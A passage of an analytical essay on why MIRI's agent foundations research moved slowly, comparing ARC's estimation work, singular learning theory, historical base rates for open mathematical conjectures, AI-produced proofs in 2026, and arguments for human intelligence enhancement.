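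The clearest result came in May 2026. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple network without running it. The network's connection strengths are random numbers, as they are before training. The algorithm starts with the known distribution of the inputs, works out roughly how the first layer changes that distribution, and continues layer by layer.

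For a network n units wide and a typical error of ε, the computing time grows in proportion to

- n² ÷ ε² for random sampling
- n ÷ ε² for ARC's algorithm.

The algorithm therefore beats sampling at a fixed depth once the network is wide enough. In ARC's tests on networks 256 units wide with four hidden layers, it in some cases matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It often took longer to run than sampling, because ARC had not seriously tried to optimize it for the hardware.

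ARC had published the basic algorithm in 2022. It says its researchers found the details that made the algorithm accurate only because they had set out to beat sampling. This is some of the best evidence for the feedback explanation, because the same organization improved its own earlier idea once it could score its attempts.

A score also lets strangers contribute, because they only need to improve it, whereas MIRI needed recruits who shared its taste in problems. ARC set up a public contest to improve the algorithm, with at least $100,000 in prizes. In *Structure-Aware Estimation for Random ReLU MLPs*, Stewart and Xie (2026) measured random networks and found that their units are almost certainly off, almost certainly on, or uncertain. They then designed an entry that treats these three groups differently.

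Yet ARC's progress sped up while it was moving away from realistic models. *Low probability estimation*, a talk from October 2025, describes how the team first tested its methods on small transformers, the type of network behind language models, and then turned to theory about simpler, random networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* covers problems that don't involve neural networks at all, such as estimating the number of ways to satisfy a random logical formula. So the researchers seem to have benefited more from having a precise target than from studying something close to a real AI system.

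### Predictions about training

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, which has closer ties to trained models. It deals with the fact that many different settings of a neural network's internal numbers, or weights, can produce the same behavior.

Suppose training has found a good setting of the weights, and consider the nearby settings whose error is at most ε higher. When ε is very small, halving it leaves about 2^(−λ) of their volume, where λ is the solution's local learning coefficient. If λ is 3, for example, an eighth of the volume remains. A low λ means that the weights can change in many ways without raising the error much.

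The theory predicts which of two solutions, A and B, an ideal Bayesian learner will prefer if both fit n training examples equally well. Ignoring smaller terms, the odds in favor of A are

n^(λ_B − λ_A) to 1.

With 1,000 examples and a difference of 1, the odds are 1,000 to 1 for the solution with the lower coefficient.

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, used this to control what small networks learned. They trained networks to recognize balanced brackets. A network could solve the task by checking that the brackets were properly nested, or only that the numbers of opening and closing brackets were equal. Both solutions fit the training data perfectly, though they give different answers on a string like ")(". Wang and Murfet calculated how each training example affected the coefficient of each solution, then reweighted the examples, which changed the proportion of networks that learned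 each solution. In a language model with 3 million parameters, they used the same approach to speed up or delay the development of a circuit that continues repeated patterns.

These experiments tested whether the theorems apply to real training. The theorems concern an ideal Bayesian learner, but developers train networks by gradient descent, and nobody has proved that the two prefer the same solutions. If the interventions had failed, the theorems would still have been correct, but researchers would have had reason to doubt their relevance to real networks.

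*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) applied related measurements to a 14-million-parameter language model and found that the model had learned to respond to hundreds of patterns, from basic syntax to the conventions of particular subjects. Even this model is very small compared with the largest current ones, which have trillions of parameters.

### Did these programs move faster?

ARC and the singular learning theorists have recently produced results that outsiders can check against real computations, which agent foundations researchers have rarely done. But neither group was clearly faster than MIRI at its best. Garrabrant needed only about seven months to pass the Benford test. Like ARC's goal, the test let him reject bad ideas quickly, but it required no experiments.

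The comparison is also unfair to MIRI in some ways. Arb Research estimated that 10 to 50 full-time equivalents work on how networks develop during training, the area that includes singular learning theory, while MIRI had about five theorists. Christiano says that ARC's researchers now use extensive AI assistance, which hardly existed for most of MIRI's program. Neyman's judgment of ARC's pace comes from inside the organization, as did Soares's optimistic reports on MIRI's undisclosed research. However, ARC has published an algorithm and code that others can test.

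The faster progress has also been on different questions. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Mike Winer, 2026) describes ARC's whole plan, which is to watch a network during training, record each new structure as it forms, use this record to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and train the network to reduce that chance. The results so far are mainly about the estimates for random networks. ARC does not yet fully understand a single nontrivial example of how to identify structure and use it.

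Winer thinks ARC has most neglected the question of what an AI should be aligned to, and does not expect to be able to test techniques for it for years. ARC also hopes to detect when a model does well for the wrong reasons, but nobody has stated this goal as an exact conjecture. These questions resemble value learning and corrigibility, where MIRI got stuck too. Researchers who follow measurable goals may make faster progress partly because they leave such questions for later.

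Neither program has yet had much feedback from applications. Resolution's *Sequent scale and automation* announced a new nonprofit formed by UK AI Security Institute researchers and Timaeus, where Wang and Murfet worked. The announcement says no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet affected how developers train the most advanced models. Resolution plans to combine proofs with experiments so that each can catch false progress the other misses. It hopes to raise at least $100 million, about twice what MIRI spent from 2013 to 2024.

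### What would count for or against the explanation

Two of the 2014 problems count against this explanation, because a lack of data was not the obstacle in either. The theorists could check every design for the shutdown button on paper and still found none that worked. In the bomb problem, everyone agrees on what will happen if the person takes each box, so no experiment can show which choice is rational.

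The explanation is more plausible for questions about how AI systems represent the world and acquire goals. Natural latents offer a possible test. Researchers could train two models on the same data, look for a concept in one that meets the conditions of the theorem, and check whether they can translate it into the concepts of the other. If failures in such tests led theorists to better definitions, and they then solved problems they had been stuck on for years, this would be strong evidence that they had lacked data. Altair's critic mentioned that Wentworth had already tried to turn his theory into a product and failed. That is only weak evidence against the theory, because a product can fail for many reasons.

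ARC may provide evidence sooner. Christiano gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete, and thinks that if it is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. If its methods soon work on trained networks, that will suggest a measurable goal can help theorists solve problems that once looked too vague to attack. If the methods keep failing even on small trained networks, where ARC can score every attempt, the difficulty of the problems will explain the failure better than a lack of feedback.

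## Do long-open problems in mathematics and logic explain the pace?

If MIRI's problems were very hard for anyone, comparable questions in mathematics and logic should also have taken decades. Many of them did, and ten years is short by that standard. But in 2026 AI systems settled many old problems very quickly, and some of those had stayed open mainly because few people had worked on them.

### How long conjectures stay open

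In 2014 the research group AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when each was posed and when, if ever, it was settled. The group updated the list in 2020. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* reports that the data closely fit an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years.

Nobody knows how long the unsolved conjectures will stay open, so the group used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a method from medical statistics. Suppose 100 conjectures were still open at age 20, and mathematicians settled five of them before age 30. The estimated chance of staying open from 20 to 30 is then 95%, and multiplying the chances for successive periods gives the curve. A conjecture that is still open today counts for every period it has stayed open and then drops out of the calculation.

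On the fitted curve, the share of conjectures still open after t years is

2^(−t ÷ 117).

The chance that one of these conjectures is still open is 94% after ten years, 74% after 50 and 55% after a century. If the six problems on MIRI's 2014 agenda behaved like these conjectures, the chance of solving at least one in ten years would be about 30%. MIRI's theorists largely solved one of the six, logical uncertainty, in less than two years.

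On a curve of this shape, a conjecture that is already 150 years old is as likely to be settled in the next ten years as a new one. This is surprising, because if conjectures differed greatly in difficulty, mathematicians should settle the easy ones early and the remaining ones more and more slowly. Perhaps the growing number of mathematicians made up for this. The curve may also hide a slowdown, since its last hundred years rest on few data points.

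### Which problems get onto the lists

Bergal's main warning is that the list contains only conjectures people remember. A conjecture may be famous because it was hard to solve. Suppose mathematicians pose 1,000 questions in a year and answer 900 of them within five years. The other 100 become well known, and half of those are still open a century later. Someone who studies only the well-known questions will find a half-life of 100 years, although mathematicians answered most of the original questions within five.

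A fair sample would include every problem posed in a given period. Hilbert's 1900 list is fairer in one respect than a list of famous conjectures, because he chose his 23 problems before anyone knew how they would turn out. Max Dehn solved the third that same year by showing that one cannot always cut up a solid with flat faces and reassemble the pieces into another of the same volume. Josip Plemelj answered the twenty-first in 1908, though Andrei Bolibrukh found in 1989 that a stricter reading of the question has the opposite answer. Ludwig Bieberbach settled part of the eighteenth in 1910. After ten years, mathematicians had finished about two of the 23, or 9%.

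Mathematicians now agree that nine of Hilbert's problems have clear solutions and that five are still open. Two were too vague to solve, and the other seven are disputed or only partly settled. But Hilbert picked problems that had already resisted attempts, such as the Riemann hypothesis from 1859, so his list also leans toward hard ones.

Paul Erdős's problems are closer to a fair sample. He posed thousands of them, from trivial to profound, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom has collected as many as he could, including obscure ones, on a website. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) counted 565 solved and 652 open in August. Erdős died in 1996, so all of them are at least about 30 years old, and 54% were still open. On AI Impacts' curve, about 74% of famous conjectures would still be open after 50 years. Erdős's problems therefore seem to get solved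 somewhat faster than famous ones, though AI had contributed to some of the recent solutions.

MIRI's agenda has a selection effect too, because the institute listed only problems it had not yet solved. Scoring the program by the six problems of 2014 therefore gives it no credit for earlier results, such as the 2013 proof that two FairBots cooperate. A fair sample would include every question the researchers asked, even those they answered in a week or dropped without telling anyone, and nobody outside MIRI can assemble one.

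### Foundational questions

The closest precedents for agent foundations are questions about the basic concepts of mathematics, and these took very different lengths of time.

In 1878 Georg Cantor proposed the continuum hypothesis, that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Kurt Gödel showed in 1940 that the standard axioms of set theory cannot refute it, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that they cannot prove it. Nobody had written down those axioms when Cantor posed the question. Gödel and Cohen's answer was complete 85 years after Cantor's proposal, and mathematicians still disagree about whether it counts as a solution.

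The decision problem, which led Turing to his 1936 paper, took only eight years to resolve. Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann posed it in 1928, and Church and Turing each showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every statement of logic, whether it is provable. But one could also count from much earlier. Gottfried Leibniz had imagined settling arguments by calculation in the seventeenth century, and Gottlob Frege published the first modern system of logic in 1879. Hilbert and Ackermann could pose the problem precisely only because Frege and his successors had given "provable" an exact meaning.

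Probability took longer. Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat worked out how to divide the stakes of an unfinished game in 1654. Hilbert's sixth problem, in 1900, asked for axioms for parts of physics, including probability, and Andrei Kolmogorov gave the accepted ones for probability in 1933:

- No event has a negative probability.
- The probability that something happens is 1.
- If no two events in a list can happen together, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities, even if the list is infinite.

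A student can learn Kolmogorov's axioms of probability in a few minutes. They came 279 years after Pascal and Fermat's letters and 33 years after Hilbert's request, partly because Kolmogorov relied on a theory of length and area that Henri Lebesgue developed only at the start of the twentieth century.

Hilbert's research program resembles MIRI's more closely than any single problem does. In the early 1920s he set out to prove, by elementary methods, that the axioms of mathematics never lead to a contradiction. Gödel's theorems of 1931 showed that this was impossible for key areas of mathematics. Some of the best logicians had spent about ten years on a goal they could not reach. Nobody takes this as a sign that they lacked talent. Their work also made the idea of a formal proof precise enough for Gödel and Turing to study it.

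### MIRI's questions before MIRI

Most of MIRI's topics are older than the institute. In 1950, the statistician I. J. Good discussed how the probability of a mathematical statement can change before anyone proves it. He later called such probabilities "dynamic" because thinking alone can change them. For example, a chess player who knows all the rules still revises the odds of winning after studying the position.

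In 1962 the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka proposed an influential model of knowledge in which a person knows whatever is true in every possible world that fits what they have learned. Mathematical truths hold in every possible world, so this person knows all of them. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience. In 1975 Hintikka suggested also counting "impossible" worlds that look possible to someone who has not calculated far enough. Logical induction similarly values a trader's bets under assignments of truth values that may later prove impossible.

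In 1964, Haim Gaifman worked out how to assign probabilities to the sentences of formal logic in a way that respects the laws of logic. Garrabrant and his colleagues used this notion of coherence in their work on logical induction. Gaifman also studied the requirement about general laws that logical induction fails to meet. In 1967, Hacking proposed weaker rules for human reasoners.

The problem also came up in the philosophy of science. In 1980 Clark Glymour asked how Mercury's long-known orbit could have supported Einstein's theory in 1915, since a Bayesian learns nothing from evidence already known. Daniel Garber answered in 1983 that Einstein had learned a logical fact, that his theory implies the observed orbit. Garber's answer needs an account of learning logical facts, which standard probability theory does not supply.

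The trust problem goes back to Gödel's 1931 theorem that a consistent system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. In 1939 Turing published a study of sequences of formal systems, each of which adds the statement that the previous one is consistent. MIRI's simplest workaround for the Löbian obstacle has much the same structure. Löb's theorem came quickly. Leon Henkin asked in 1952 whether a sentence that asserts its own provability is provable, and Martin Löb proved in 1955 that it is.

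The physicist William Newcomb came up with Newcomb's problem around 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. By the late 1970s philosophers had developed causal decision theory, largely in response to it. Functional decision theory appeared 48 years after Nozick's paper, and philosophers still disagree about whether to take one box or both.

A decade is not slow compared with these cases. Logical uncertainty had been an open problem for 66 years when MIRI published its definition, and philosophers have disagreed about Newcomb's problem for 57. But few people worked on these questions full-time for most of that period, which makes their age hard to interpret. Garrabrant took less than three years to find logical induction, so the problem cannot have required most of those 66 years.

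### Proving and defining

An important difference between MIRI's problems and famous conjectures is that a conjecture is already an exact statement, while a researcher who wants to define "computation", "probability" or "agent" starts without one. Mathematicians, and increasingly computers, can check a proof or refutation of a conjecture, but nobody can prove that a definition is the right one. People accept a definition gradually, because it covers the clear cases, because different approaches arrive at equivalent definitions, or because they can build on it.

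Most of the agenda's problems require finding the right definition. Garrabrant's central achievement was the logical induction criterion, and the basic existence theorem followed within a day. Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of logical counterfactuals, so there is not yet a conjecture about them to prove. The shutdown button problem lies between finding a definition and proving a conjecture, since its requirements are clear enough for people to recognize failures.

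A few of MIRI's results answered questions that others had already stated fairly precisely. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players learn to predict one another if each assigns some probability to what the others actually do. This raised the question of which broad sets of strategies could satisfy that condition. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein gave an answer 23 years later. Outsiders could recognize this kind of success because the question did not come from MIRI.

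The half-life of 117 years therefore applies only loosely to agent foundations. It measures the time after someone has stated a conjecture and leaves out the time spent finding a statement worth proving. For probability, that search took all the time. But a good definition can make the remaining work short, as it did for Turing.

Mathematicians who study AI have stressed the same difference. Early in 2026 a group of them published First Proof, ten research problems they had solved, keeping the answers private so that no AI model could have seen them. According to Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026), they pointed out that most modern research is working out what the question is rather than solving a well-specified problem.

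### What AI systems solved in 2026

The base rates for proofs stopped describing the present in 2026. The table lists four of the year's best-known results.

| Conjecture | Posed | Outcome | Month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture | 1946 | False | May |
| Jacobian conjecture | 1939 | False in three dimensions | July |
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | True | November |
| Valiant's conjecture | 1979 | True | November |

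The unit distance problem is to find how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős knew arrangements with slightly more than n such pairs, and conjectured that the number can never grow like n to a fixed power above 1. Most mathematicians believed him. OpenAI tried an internal model on a collection of Erdős's problems, and the model found an infinite family of counterexamples to this conjecture. The model had no special training for mathematics. It used algebraic number theory, which nobody had successfully applied to this problem.

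In October OpenAI published papers on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 have full solutions, which is about 6% of all the problems the model tried. Each result took on average about three hours of ordinary computing for one of OpenAI's premium chatbots. By coincidence, 6% is also the share of famous conjectures that mathematicians would settle in ten years on AI Impacts' curve. The two sets of problems are different, but the model's speed is still remarkable.

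One of the October papers concerned the Riemann hypothesis, which is about where a function closely tied to the prime numbers equals zero. The relevant zeros all lie in a vertical strip, and the hypothesis is that they are all on its center line. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in thin, narrowing slivers at the strip's edges. The model ruled them out in an eighth of the strip on each side. Tim Santens, one of the mathematicians quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had considered such a result "complete science fiction".

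On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the whole hypothesis, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several checking programs. In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* had said the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier.

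Three days after that, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of Leslie Valiant's conjecture, which concerns two similar formulas. For a table of numbers with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger tables have many more terms, but a clever method computes the determinant quickly anyway. Valiant conjectured that no comparably fast method exists for the permanent, if one may only add and multiply. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains Anthropic's result: for a table with n rows, the number of operations must grow at least as fast as

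2^(c × (log n)^(4/3)),

for some fixed c above zero. This is more than any fixed power of n.

Valiant's question is a simplified, algebraic version of the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. P versus NP was posed in 1971 and is still open. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, raised his confidence that P does not equal NP from 95% to 96% after the November proofs, and would not guess whether a proof was a week or a year away.

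### Did age ever measure difficulty?

Some of these problems had stayed open because hardly anyone had tried them. Early in 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind used its Gemini model on 700 of Erdős's problems that Bloom's website listed as open. The model solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. On Christmas Day 2025, an undergraduate, Kevin Barreto, announced an AI solution to another, but within hours someone pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in 1977.

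In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Terence Tao described the models of that spring as "very good at scouring big lists of problems for low-hanging fruit", work that people found tedious. A problem's reputation may also deter anyone who might solve it. Barreto and his friend Liam Price noticed that GPT-5.2 made little headway when told that a problem was open, so they presented the problem as easier than it was.

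Neglect can't fully explain AI's success on open problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the ten problems chosen for an August release all mattered to specialists, and that nobody had made progress on the main result for at least ten years. The mathematician Timothy Gowers said a model had twice solved, at its first attempt, a problem he had spent considerable time on, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. In November, three computer scientists used AI to find a faster way to connect all the points of a network at the lowest total cost. Aaronson recalled that his wife, Dana, had worked on that problem for about two years.

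In cases like these, a problem may have stayed open because the person who could solve it never came across it. Roman Sauer, another of the mathematicians who responded to the October release, has a favorite trick that replaces one kind of geometric object with another. He found it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought could hardly be further apart. No specialist in either problem was likely to know the trick, and Sauer could not try it on every problem. Even a large coordinated effort can miss a shorter route. Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni's Geometric Complexity Theory program attacked Valiant's question with advanced algebra for more than two decades. The November proofs don't use that theory and end with diagonalization, which Cantor introduced in 1891.

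The Riemann hypothesis looks hard in a stronger sense. Alpöge guided Claude through months of work, and Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. One number theorist thought the argument drew on most of the field's work from the last 50 years. If it needs that work, mathematicians in 1900 could not have produced this proof however hard they tried, though a shorter one may exist.

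Experts' judgments also predict a problem's difficulty better than its age does. Bloom picked 68 of the 652 open Erdős problems for their interest and difficulty. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems $300 worth of computing for each problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them, and the other four systems solved none.

How long a problem stays open depends on how much people work on it, whether the necessary tools exist, whether anyone knows all of them, and how deep the problem is. An obscure question that attracts one person for a week every five years has received only 20 weeks of work after a century. MIRI's 50 or so researcher-years are far more than that, but tiny compared with the work mathematicians have put into the Riemann hypothesis.

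This weakens the argument that old problems excuse MIRI's pace. Long-open problems show that able people often fail for decades, but not that the problems were beyond human ability or that the number of people made no difference. The 2026 results do not show that the agenda was easy either, because these AI systems settled questions that people had already stated exactly. Before GPT-5.2 found a new formula in particle physics early that year, physicists had identified the problem and the special case worth studying. A model given the problem of logical counterfactuals would first have to work out what counts as an answer.

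A theorem that rules out whole families of methods is a better sign of a problem's difficulty than its age. Complexity theorists have proved several for P versus NP, ruling out many natural approaches. Agent foundations has a few as well, including Löb's theorem and Sawin and Demski's result on logical uncertainty. Nobody has proved anything comparable for the shutdown button as MIRI posed it in 2015. A proof that no preference can meet all the requirements at once would explain the failures much better than the eleven years that have passed.

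## Would more able researchers have done better?

Soares and Yudkowsky want humans to become smarter before attempting alignment, mainly because they expect researchers at today's level of ability to eventually accept a wrong solution and build a superintelligence on it. MIRI's published work gives this fear little support, since its theorists usually noticed when their own proposals failed. Their more common problem was a shortage of ideas, and their record can't show whether smarter people would have had more.

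### The case for enhancement

On the website of If Anyone Builds It, Soares and Yudkowsky compare alignment researchers with alchemists. Knowing how to turn lead into gold should feel different from merely believing that one knows, but the alchemists could not tell the difference. Chemists could learn from failed experiments, whereas people who build a misaligned superintelligence may not get a second attempt. Soares and Yudkowsky therefore want researchers who succeed whenever they expect to. They think people one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might notice their own rationalizing well enough to do this.

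On this view, extra time is no substitute for better judgment. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 proposed solutions would work, and researchers accept 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. They accept 9 good proposals and 99 bad ones, so an accepted proposal has about an 8% chance of working. Another century of proposals would not change that figure. If smarter researchers accepted just one in a thousand of the bad ones, the chance would rise to about 90%. The numbers are invented, but the reasoning fits Yudkowsky's guess, quoted in *Upgrading the AI Safety Community*, that unenhanced researchers with a hundred years to work would pick "a plausible-sounding non-solution" and kill everyone.

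Tsvi Benson-Tilsen puts more weight on ideas. He spent seven years at MIRI and then co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, which promotes engineering the genes that children inherit, according to Doom Debates' *Former MIRI Researcher Solving AI Alignment by Engineering Smarter Human Babies* (2025). Writing as tsvibt, he argues that doing good takes more understanding than doing harm. Anyone can cut a patient with a knife, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. People can often learn such things by trial and error, but if the first error would kill everyone, they have to work out the answer in advance. He argues that this requires ideas, and that coming up with them requires brainpower.

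He uses the same argument against the worry that smarter people would also build dangerous AI sooner. AI developers can try, fail and try again, so he expects extra intelligence to help them less than it helps people who must succeed the first time. He also thinks more intelligent developers would find the danger harder to ignore, though he concedes that very smart people can deceive themselves. This is plausible, but he doesn't estimate how many enhanced people would join each side. His *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* compares techniques in a table whose numbers he repeatedly calls made up.

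Enhancement is also only part of the plan. Soares and Yudkowsky want governments to stop AI development first, and then to give a large number of enhanced researchers years or decades to work. If those researchers succeeded, we couldn't credit their intelligence alone, because they would also have the time and colleagues that MIRI's theorists lacked. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, offers another reason for enhancement that doesn't depend on MIRI's record: smarter people might design better treaties and institutions even if they couldn't solve alignment.

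### Did the theorists fool themselves?

The program published few confident false solutions, though it should have produced many if poor judgment had been the main obstacle. MIRI's researchers themselves pointed out the flaws in their workarounds for the Löbian obstacle, their shutdown button designs, and their agents based on logical induction.

The private work looks worse. Soares announced a solution to the successor problem, but it never appeared, and he was too hopeful about the main undisclosed project. Someone who distrusts human judgment can fairly say that a plan for aligning a superintelligence would resemble that project more than a theorem, since no proof could settle whether it would work. But that argument would rest on one failed project and the history of science, not on ten years of mathematics.

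Benson-Tilsen's version fits the mathematics better, because nobody has found a good definition of logical counterfactuals or a design for the shutdown button. In *An important thing that the AGI alignment field never understood*, he warns against responding to the failure of MIRI's older research by simply trying something else. A mind's goals will last as it changes only if something about them makes them last, and he thinks any approach to alignment has to deal with this. However, we would also expect a shortage of ideas if the work just needed more people or more years.

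Much of the program's best work came from one person, Garrabrant, who led logical induction, Cartesian frames and finite factored sets. One would expect this if ability was the limit, but a few people produce a large share of the work in most sciences. In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka found that for every 100 authors with one paper, there were about 25 with two and 11 with three. Differences in ability could cause this pattern, but so could luck, or early success that brings a researcher more time and better colleagues.

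Adding bright newcomers didn't obviously help. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* describes a later team that grew from three people to six. They first tried to understand how an AI's abilities might generalize to new situations when its alignment didn't, then turned to idealized versions of goal-directed thinking. They usually dropped a problem after a few days or months because it was intractable or wasn't what they wanted. Kwa was "pretty underwhelmed" with the results. The team may have lacked exceptional talent, but it had unusual supervision, with Soares talking to the members for about four hours a day in one week out of six.

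### Why a selected group says little about ability

MIRI hired only highly able people, which makes it harder to learn from its staff how much ability matters. Statisticians call this problem range restriction. For example, height predicts scoring much less well among professional basketball players, who are nearly all tall, than it would in a random crowd.

Suppose ability and research output have a correlation of 0.5 in the whole population. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in output that goes with ability, which is 25%. Luck, health, choice of problem and everything else make up the other 75%. Now take a group whose ability varies only 0.3 times as much. Ability contributes 0.25 × 0.3², or 0.0225, while everything else still contributes 0.75. Within this group, the correlation is

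√(0.0225 ÷ (0.0225 + 0.75)) = 0.17.

Ability now accounts for only about 3% of the variation in output, although a given increase in ability still adds exactly as much to output as before. In a team of ten, chance could easily produce an observed correlation from about −0.5 to 0.7. An investigator would need data on about 270 researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting the true correlation.

The problem is worse because MIRI wanted research taste as well as talent, and may have accepted people who had enough of the two combined. If so, its less talented recruits would tend to have better taste, and could do as well as their colleagues even if talent mattered a great deal.

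So the fact that some of MIRI's strongest mathematicians proved no more than the others doesn't show that ability is unimportant, nor does the team's failure show that more able researchers would have succeeded. Supporters of enhancement have to extend a trend from ordinary people to people more able than anyone alive. On the assumptions above, someone three standard deviations more able than MIRI's average would produce 1.5 standard deviations more, where both standard deviations are for the whole population. The benefit could be much larger if the problem requires a minimum level of talent, or close to nothing if researchers mainly lack data. MIRI never employed such a person, so its record can't show which is true.

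### Eminent people from other fields

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of dangers he wrote for MIRI, Yudkowsky argued that nobody could pay "legible geniuses" from other fields $5 million each and expect great alignment work. He wrote that such people have usually proved themselves where they can quickly see whether a result is good, and might do much worse without that feedback. He thought they would not know where the real difficulties were, and that the people paying them couldn't tell good work from bad. He conceded that very talented people, especially those in their twenties who were interested and had done the reading, had a better chance than a random stranger. He preferred to promise large retroactive rewards for good work.

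He said the missing ability was specifically that of noticing deadly problems without anyone pointing them out, and he admitted that he didn't know how to teach it. It isn't obvious that raising general intelligence would produce this ability. Benson-Tilsen argues that judgment and wisdom are themselves difficult mental tasks, so smarter people should be better at them.

The same list contains a remark that fits badly with the case for enhancement. In describing a world that survives, Yudkowsky imagined that half the people going into string theory had gone into alignment instead "and made real progress there". String theorists are very able, but not enhanced. So in 2022 he seems to have thought that existing talent could achieve a good deal if it started early enough and worked on the right problems.

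Scott Aaronson's time at OpenAI is a partial test of the advice against hiring eminent outsiders. Aaronson, a leading complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, worked on the theory of AI safety at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024. His best-known result there was a way to watermark text written by a language model so that someone with a secret key can recognize it.

1. For each next word, the model gives every candidate a probability p.
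2. The secret key and the few words just before are used to calculate a number r between 0 and 1 for each candidate. These numbers look random to anyone without the key.
3. The system chooses the candidate with the highest value of r^(1/p).

Suppose one candidate word has a probability of 80% and an r of 0.3, while the other has a probability of 20% and an r of 0.9. Their scores are 0.22 and 0.59, so the system chooses the less likely word. Over many choices, each candidate is still chosen as often as its probability requires, so a reader sees no difference. But the chosen words tend to have high values of r, and someone with the key can detect this in a long enough passage.

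The method is elegant, and OpenAI built a working prototype, but a person can remove the watermark by having another program reword the text. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2024 that OpenAI had not released the watermarking tool, and that nearly 30% of ChatGPT users in a company survey said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't.

By his own account, Aaronson worked on problems like this one because they were concrete enough for him to make progress. He had stayed away from AI safety for years because he saw neither clear mathematical questions nor experiments that could show researchers their mistakes. At OpenAI he had regular calls with Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist. Aaronson recalled in a lecture that Sutskever would encourage his concrete projects but ask for the mathematical definition of goodness, or for what it would mean in complexity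 theory for an AI to love humanity. Aaronson promised to keep thinking about it, but found it hard to make progress on anything so vast.

His experience matches Yudkowsky's prediction, since a celebrated theorist solved a well-defined problem and did not take on the central ones. It also suggests that he was held back more by the lack of a question he could apply mathematics to than by a lack of mathematical ability. But this is one person's experience over two years, and he did not spend them on MIRI's agenda.

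### AI as the more able newcomer

If the researchers' ability was what limited the program, much more able newcomers should quickly get further. AI systems now surpass most mathematicians in one respect, proving statements that someone has already written down. They have helped agent foundations researchers with calculations and proofs but have not produced the theory the program sought.

In March 2026 someone on LessWrong asked *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*. A colleague of David Lorell, who co-wrote the paper on natural latents, answered that Lorell tried to hand work to language models at least once a day. They were most useful as a better search engine, for finding known facts relevant to a problem. They occasionally completed a proof that was technically dense but conceptually simple, and they dramatically sped up the pair's programming. On anything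 new they were "almost always useless", stringing together relevant-sounding words that made no sense.

Another participant later asked whether two newer models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol, had changed this. The participant had noticed no significant difference but had become lazy about testing. The reply was that it was too early to tell. Both models were definitely better at what earlier ones already did fairly well, and the pair were still testing them.

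Other reports are more favorable. *AI #176 Part 1* reports that Yudkowsky found Fable a large step up in its grasp of decision theory. In October, *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026) credited AI with substantial help on the mathematics. The post studies people who end up in bad equilibria with their own future selves, for instance by sabotaging their own plans. This topic is close to the program's interest in whether an agent can trust its successors.

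These reports are anecdotes, but in August Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues measured some of the relevant skills in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (2026). They built three tests of how well models reason about questions that nobody can settle by experiment or proof.

| Test | What the model has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | Answer 407 multiple-choice questions, about copies of itself or accurate predictions of its behavior | Fable 5 got 98% right |
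| Judging arguments | Rate arguments against a stated position as experts rated them | The best models were well below the estimated ceiling |
| Consistency | Give probabilities and preferences that don't contradict one another | The best models were well below the estimated ceiling |

The decision theory questions have answers that experts can agree on. A model may be able to work out what a theory recommends in Newcomb's problem but not whether the theory is right. Judging arguments is closer to what a theorist does when deciding whether an idea is worth pursuing, and the models were weaker at it.

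One researcher rated nearly all the arguments, so part of the gap could reflect personal taste. To check, Cooper and colleagues had four to six people independently rate about 50 of the arguments and then discuss them for seven or eight hours. The experts agreed with one another much more than the models agreed with them. The gap may not last, because overall scores had risen steadily since late 2024. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that in about a year, models would start to reach the test's limit on judging arguments.

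### Proving theorems and choosing concepts

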